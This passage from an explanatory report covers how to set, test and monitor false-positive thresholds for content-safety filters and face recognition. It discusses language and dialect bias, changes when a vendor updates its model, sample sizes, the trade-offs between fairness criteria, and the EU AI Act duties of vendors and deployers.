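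### Languages

Perspective's scores differed between languages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite research in which it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. OpenAI reported that its 2024 moderation model beat its predecessor in 98 percent of 40 languages tested, but the comparison measured ranking quality, not false positives at a threshold.

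False positives are still a problem for multilingual guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that treated non-Latin script by itself as a sign of danger. Extra training reduced this fault, but false positives remained the guard's main error.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a later version, tested on 29,053 replies in 17 languages, wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless replies and missed 360 harmful ones. Since 16.6 percent of the replies were harmful, these counts work out to a false positive rate of about 6 percent and a miss rate of about 7 percent. The other model in the same release misses more than it over-flags. A deployer that switches between them could therefore trade one kind of error for the other without changing a threshold.

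The effect of language also varies between guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that monitor AI agents. False positive rates rose significantly for seven guards in Turkish, five in German and none in French. For five small general-purpose guards taken together, the rate rose by 0.9 percentage points in Swahili and Amharic. An increase of that size would raise a planned false positive rate of 0.1 percent to 1 percent for speakers of those languages, and a deployer with mostly English traffic would hardly notice it in its overall rate.

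### Dialect and reclaimed words

Toxicity classifiers have long produced unequal false positives within English. In 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers published findings that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Studies from 2019 onward found that both academic classifiers and Perspective over-flagged African American English. Jigsaw ran a public competition to reduce the bias.

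The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues shows that commercial filters still relied heavily on words for identity groups. Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people in one data set, although half were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Two coders recorded reasons for a sample of false positives, and dialect made up 1 to 7 percent of their entries, depending on the filter. The false positive rate for people who write in dialect could still be high, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how much of the harmless text was in dialect.

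Most recent evidence on guard models addresses a narrower question than deployment shift. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had labeled each post. None of the systems agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

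Chance and Chang also added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so a better-written policy may not fix the problem. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to some guards. Llama Guard 3 never classified the slur itself, and Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" verdict as labeling the slur derogatory, even though something else in the post might have triggered the verdict.

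Dialect bias also appears in reward models, which score replies during a language model's training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found these models about 4 percent less accurate on African American Language than on what the researchers call White Mainstream English. False positive rates by dialect are harder to find for current guards. Hu's benchmark, for example, does not break down its results by group or dialect.

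### Stored thresholds after an update

Mistral, like OpenAI, warns that custom policies based on its scores can require recalibration as it improves the model. For example, a deployer can't simply copy settings from Mistral's deprecated 2411 model to its replacement, 2603. The earlier documentation had one category for dangerous and criminal content, and the new documentation has two, so a threshold for the old category has no direct equivalent. Mistral's sample settings use a threshold of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm with both models, but they don't show that 0.1 produces the same error rates in each.

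Jigsaw retrained its Perspective model without giving users version numbers or a record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labeled toxic fell by 49 percent.

Most of the changes were downward, but some scores rose sharply. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) lists one prompt whose score went from 0.11 to 0.89. A deployer could lower its threshold to flag as many texts as before, but it would no longer flag the same ones. Stored Perspective thresholds will have no model to apply to after December 31, 2026, because Jigsaw is shutting the service down and won't offer direct migration support, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

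The code samples in OpenAI's guide use the name "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind that name may change. OpenAI's June 2026 document still describes the September 2024 version, which suggests that the company had not replaced it by then. A deployer that relies on the name still has to watch for a change, because its code will stay the same when the model changes.

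Updating the language model can also affect how well an unchanged filter works. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that after a model received harmless extra training in several languages, a filter flagged more of its replies, with the largest increase in Korean, which was not among the training languages. Human readers who didn't know which version of the model had written each reply also found more harmful replies after the training, but the increase they found was only 40 to 75 percent as large as the filter's. The filter also flagged more replies to harmless prompts.

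### When the right answer is unknown

Reliably labeled harmless requests are harder to produce in bulk than face comparisons, because someone has to judge each request. Face recognition testers can pair labeled photos of different people to produce millions of comparisons with known answers. Requests are also open-ended, so even a large sample will miss topics, slang and formats that appear later.

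Some users also adapt to the filter by rewording blocked requests, including harmless ones, and coded language changes over time. The threshold therefore influences the traffic it is later applied to, which happens much less with a camera at a boarding gate.

When a request is wrongly blocked, there is often no proof of the error comparable to the fingerprint check that showed police in Reno had stopped the wrong person. The deployer doesn't know what the user intended and may never hear from them again. Reviewers can disagree even when they have the full text. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) based a safety benchmark on regulations from 13 jurisdictions and kept only items on which at least four of five language models agreed. Human annotators still agreed with the labels only 81.6 percent of the time.

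The audit of commercial filters had the same problem. In 11 to 24 percent of their entries for false positives, depending on the filter, coders recorded that they were unsure or that the text was hateful after all. When people disagree about this many cases, a measured false positive rate of 0.1 percent depends heavily on who labeled the text.

A deployer can monitor the scores for changes without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) presents a method that detected a change in the distribution of scores in 694 of 800 test cases, with false alarm rates of 2 to 10 percent. Someone still has to read a sample of the requests after an alarm, because the same change can occur when harmful requests become more common or when harmless ones start to score higher.

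## Setting and checking a threshold on local data

A deployer can set its own threshold from its own traffic or cameras instead of accepting the vendor's number, then test it and keep testing it. The example here is again the chatbot whose safety filter checks 1 million harmless requests and about 1,000 harmful ones a day, but most of the steps are the same for face searches.

### Choosing the tolerable error

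If the chatbot receives a million harmless requests a day and reviewers can handle 1,000 wrongly flagged ones, the false positive rate can be at most 0.1 percent. The deployer should also set a minimum hit rate in advance, because a filter that flags nothing meets any limit on false positives.

The unit of measurement also matters, because a wrong-flag rate that looks small per request can be intolerable per user. If errors are independent, a user who sends 50 harmless requests a day, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong flag, has about a 5 percent chance of at least one wrong flag on a given day and a 78 percent chance over a month.

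### Collecting local cases

Next, the deployer draws a random sample of its own traffic and records its scores. Even real requests from another service are a poor substitute. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. With 10,000 messages, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

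Cleaning a sample can also distort it. The researchers dropped WildChat conversations that carried a toxicity flag, which removed harmful messages but probably also some harmless ones that look harmful. Among the harmless messages, those tend to have the highest scores, so a threshold set without them will be too low for real traffic.

Reviewers can measure false positives by labeling only part of the sample. When only one request in 1,000 is harmful, nearly the whole sample is harmless, and only high-scoring requests can become false positives, so reviewers can start at the highest score and work down. This method doesn't work for police searches of a custody database, where measuring false positives requires volunteers known to be absent from the database.

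Careless labeling can sharply reduce the number of questions a model answers. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10 percent of their calibration labels at random, Qwen3-4B answered 8.5 percent of the test questions instead of 85 percent, because almost no threshold met the target with the apparent errors included.

### Setting the threshold

To get a false-positive rate of *q*, the deployer sets the threshold at the score that a share *q* of harmless cases exceed. The deployer should choose a *q* below the highest rate it can accept. If that limit is 0.1 percent, a filter whose true rate is exactly 0.1 percent will nearly always fail a test meant to show that its rate is below the limit.

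Suppose a deployer aims to flag 0.05 percent of harmless requests and has a sample of 20,000 requests. Ten harmless requests may then score above the threshold. Reviewers read down from the highest score, counting only harmless requests, and stop at the 11th. The filter will flag only requests that score higher than that one. Because the threshold depends on just ten cases, the true rate will usually fall between 0.03 and 0.085 percent.

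Coarse scores make a threshold harder to set, because many records can share one score and a deployer has to flag all of them or none. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used language models to rate records of AI conversations from 0 to 100 in whole numbers. A 1 percent budget allowed 38 false positives among 3,846 harmless records, but the model Kimi K3 flagged only 23.

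A deployer also has to decide how to treat text when the classifier returns no score. In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to score 394 of 116,589 pieces of text, or 0.34 percent. The researchers counted these as unflagged. A deployer that blocked them instead would exceed a 0.1 percent limit through these failures alone.

### How many cases a test needs

The threshold is fitted to the sample used to set it, so the deployer needs a held-out sample to test it. The table shows roughly how many harmless cases that held-out sample must contain to support each claim with 95 percent confidence.

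| False positives in the test | To support a rate below 1% | To support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| 12 | 1,950 | 19,500 |

The top row is the 3/*n* rule, and a filter that meets the limit will probably still fail this test if its true rate is only moderately lower. For a limit of 1 percent, a filter with a true rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of producing no false positives in 300 cases. With 2,000 cases, it is allowed up to 12 false positives and will pass about four times in five. For a limit of 0.1 percent and a true rate of 0.05 percent, the same chance of passing requires 20,000 cases.

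A formula in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes the second sample unnecessary. If the deployer sets the threshold on *m* independent harmless cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{false positive rate} \le q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

At 95 percent confidence and 20,000 cases, the square root is 0.96 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a limit of 0.1 percent. Shrinking it to 0.05 points would take about 7.4 million cases. The bound is loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the score range that no deployer would choose. Counting errors on a held-out sample needs far fewer cases.

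Each group needs its own cases, so with ten groups the bare minimum rises to 3,000 cases in total for a 1 percent limit and 30,000 for 0.1 percent. The more realistic sample sizes rise to 20,000 and 200,000. Running ten tests also makes a lucky pass more likely. If every group's true rate were exactly at the limit, at least one group would pass by chance 40 percent of the time. To have 95 percent confidence in all ten results together, the deployer needs about 530 error-free cases per group for the 1 percent limit and 5,300 for the 0.1 percent limit.

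Reading 200,000 requests at a minute each would take more than 3,300 hours. Reading only the flagged ones, perhaps 280, would take less than five hours. Finding the group members is harder. If a language accounts for 1 percent of traffic, getting 20,000 requests in it requires collecting 2 million overall. Software can sort requests by language, but not reliably by dialect or by the writer's ethnicity.

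All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, and fifty requests from one user are not independent. *Monitoring Activations* handled this by resampling 3,619 groups of related conversations, instead of single records, to estimate its uncertainty. A deployer can get most of the benefit by sampling one case per person.

### Reporting the results

A useful report gives the number of cases and errors in each group and the highest error rate consistent with those counts. A finding of "no significant difference" between groups can mean that the test was too small to detect one, as in Britain, where three people set off Corsight's false alerts. Salem and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold only for groups with at least 30 labeled cases and used a broader group's threshold for the rest.

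Detection rates also need to be broken down by type of attack. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset their jailbreak detectors' thresholds using real users' prompts, the detectors caught some types of attack more often than others. A deployer that checked only false positives would not have known which attacks were getting through.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Sometimes a deployer can adjust old results instead of collecting many new labels. If only the base rate has changed, it can correct the old odds, as in the earlier example of a face match. With *b* as the old base rate and *b′* as the new one, the general formula is

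$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

It can even estimate the new base rate without labels. If the filter flags a share *r* of all traffic, and its hit rate *h* and false positive rate *f* have not changed, then

$$b' = \frac{r-f}{h-f}$$

The formula assumes that harmful requests still score like the old harmful ones, and harmless requests like the old harmless ones. Suppose the chatbot's filter has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and then users start writing in a new slang that raises the false positive rate to 1 percent. The share of traffic flagged rises from 0.19 to 1.09 percent. The formula attributes the whole increase to harmful requests, and puts their share of traffic at 1.1 percent when it is still 0.1 percent. The deployer would believe that 91 percent of its flags were correct, when only 8 percent were.

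Reading 50 of the flagged requests would expose the mistake. Even when the base rate really has changed, the correction may fix only part of the problem, as it did for the coding agent gpt-5-mini.

### Reweighting old cases

Reweighting adjusts for a change in the mix of inputs. The deployer weights each old labeled case by its type's current share of inputs divided by that type's share of the old data.

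Suppose the old data contain 9,000 harmless English messages, 9 of which the filter flagged, and 1,000 harmless Swahili messages, 10 of which it flagged. The overall false positive rate was 0.19 percent. If half the traffic is now in Swahili, each English message gets a weight of 0.56 and each Swahili message a weight of 5, and the estimate rises to 0.55 percent. This estimate depends mostly on the 1,000 Swahili messages, so the 10,000 weighted messages are only about as informative as 3,600 unweighted ones.

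Reweighting works only if the same input is as likely to be harmful in the new setting as in the old one, and it may not be. "I'm going to kill you" is usually harmless in the chat of a shooting game but often isn't in private messages. A company that moved its filter from game chat to private messages could reweight its old data to match the new wording perfectly and still choose the wrong threshold.

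When Salem and colleagues moved a threshold from the hard MMLU-Pro exam to the easier ARC questions, reweighting the old data raised the share of ARC questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 28.8 to 37.8 percent. That was still well below the share reached with 100 ARC labels alone. Answering more questions also doesn't prove that errors stayed under the 10 percent target, which the deployer can check only with labels from the new task. Reweighting is therefore best for deciding whether a shift is worth investigating, or for the first days of a launch.

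### Calibration against equal error rates

A deployer that reports results by group will often find unequal error rates at its threshold. Two results from criminal justice research explain why it sometimes can't equalize those rates without giving up something else.

The dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings follow from the same arithmetic. If *p* is a group's base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct and FNR the miss rate, then the false positive rate is

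$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In the data she used, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of flags are correct and the tool misses 35 percent of reoffenders. The false positive rate must then be 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants.

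Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. If scores are calibrated within each group, and people who truly belong to the positive class have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for the negative class, then either prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If these conditions hold only approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

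A filter that scores every message at either 80 or 20 percent is enough to show the conflict. The table assumes 1,000 messages from each of two groups and a threshold of 50 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 80% | 500, of which 400 harmful | 100, of which 80 harmful |
| Messages scored 20% | 500, of which 100 harmful | 900, of which 180 harmful |
| Base rate | 50% | 26% |
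| Flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 2.7% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 69% |
| Average score of harmless messages | 32% | 22% |
| Average score of harmful messages | 68% | 38% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups. Yet a harmless message from group A is about seven times as likely to be flagged as one from group B, and most harmful messages from group B are missed.

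*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that this conflict matters less than it seems. Calibration within groups is compatible with ranking cases equally well in each group, and the paper defends these as the right goals for a risk score. That is a good answer for a doctor who reads the score itself, but it doesn't help someone whose message was blocked, because the filter acts only on which side of the threshold the score falls.

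The theorems also do little to excuse the gaps in face recognition. NIST calculates false match rates only from pairs of different people, so the rates don't depend on how many pairs match, and neither proof shows that a vendor must accept the gaps NIST found. The conflict also fades as prediction improves. In the British test, Idemia's software made no errors for any group at some thresholds, so the base rates didn't matter there.

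### One threshold or several

Group-specific thresholds can equalize one error rate across groups. With the Cognitec software in Britain's national police database, a single threshold of 0.85 gave a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for white men. A threshold of 0.75 for white men would have raised their FPIR to 1.6 percent and their hit rate from 97.0 to 99.3 percent. This would have made the FPIRs roughly equal by putting more innocent white men on candidate lists, without lowering the rate for Black women.

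The legal objection to separate thresholds is that they would treat people differently because of race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. Supporters can reply that a single threshold already treats people differently in effect, since the same score is weaker evidence for some groups. This is a serious argument about fairness, but a deployer would need legal advice before relying on it.

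The practical objections are at least as serious. A camera operator doesn't know a passer-by's ethnicity, and software that guessed it would add its own errors. Many people don't fit a single category. Each threshold also needs its own labeled cases, and the smallest groups have the fewest, even though they often have the most to gain.

For most deployers, a single threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives is the better choice. NIST gives the same advice for face searches. The deployer doesn't have to classify people by group while the system is in use, although testers still need group labels. A stricter threshold causes extra misses, which can be few with accurate software and many with poor images. Where misses would rise too much, the deployer can set separate thresholds based on things it can observe without guessing anyone's identity, such as the camera, the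 image quality or perhaps the language of a request. Language can stand in for national origin, so using it requires the same legal check. For face comparisons, Adaptive Calibration is another option if the deployer has labeled local pairs.

Which error rate to equalize across groups also depends on what a flag does. Chouldechova points out that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help. If a self-harm flag shows the user a crisis line, a group with a high miss rate loses more than a group with a high false positive rate.

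### Monitoring after launch

The share of cases that trigger an alert is the easiest thing to track. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a monitor for safety classifiers that keeps a running total of evidence that errors have increased, and the same idea works for alerts. Suppose the normal alert rate is 1 in 1,000 and the deployer wants to detect a doubling. Each alert adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to a counter, and each case without an alert subtracts 0.001. The counter never drops below zero.

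At the normal rate, 1,000 cases add 0.69 and subtract about 1, so the counter keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate, they add 1.39 and subtract about 1, so the counter reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 13,000 cases. A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but slows detection. The paper's test is limited evidence of how such monitors perform elsewhere, because its 90 runs were variations on one artificial traffic stream, in which the share of a new kind of request rose to as much as 30 percent.

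After an alarm, someone has to read a sample of the alerts to find the cause. A falling alert rate deserves the same attention, since it may be the only visible sign that blurred images are causing misses.

Misses are much harder to find because they are among the cases nobody reviews. If the chatbot's filter misses 100 harmful requests a day among nearly a million others, a daily random sample of 1,000 would find one about every ten days. If 80 of the 100 are among the 10,000 requests that score just below the threshold, a sample of 1,000 from that band would find about eight. The deployer still needs a smaller random sample from the rest, because the classifier's most confident misses score below that band. With live cameras, a police force can enroll volunteers on a test watchlist and measure how often the system recognizes them when they walk past.

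The deployer should keep a set of labeled local cases and run it through the old and new versions whenever the model, the prompt or the camera changes, even if the alert rate stays the same. Individual decisions can change without affecting the total number of flags, and comparing the two versions shows which ones did. Salem and colleagues found that a few hundred labels were enough to fix a threshold that had stopped working after a prompt change. The test set also needs new cases over time, or it will gradually stop representing current traffic.

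Retesting is also needed when the gallery grows or its mix of people changes. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, says police forces should test routinely for bias, including bias from who is on the watchlist.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts some of this work on vendors and some on deployers, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as face searches of people at a distance. A general chatbot's content filter would probably fall outside these rules.

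The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires a vendor's instructions to state the accuracy a deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover the system's performance for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used and include information about the test data, but both requirements apply only "when appropriate".

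Article 13 doesn't say which error rate vendors must report, or at what threshold. A vendor could publish miss rates, which tend to look similar across groups, and leave out false match rates, which tend to look less similar. A buyer should therefore use the contract to require the missing figures, including false positives and hits for each group at the threshold the buyer plans to use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use. Police who use face recognition on recorded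 images may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the output.

None of these duties explicitly requires a deployer to test the threshold locally. A deployer could argue that it complied by following the instructions to use the vendor's threshold. The duty to monitor weighs against that argument, because it is hard to monitor a system without knowing how often it is wrong.

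Testing by group often requires sensitive data about race or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, now lets deployers process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. Under the regulation, this permission creates no obligation to test for bias.

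The amendment also delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

If a vendor puts a system on the market before the rules apply, the system is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A police force in the EU that buys face recognition software in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the Act requires the vendor to provide any accuracy figures.
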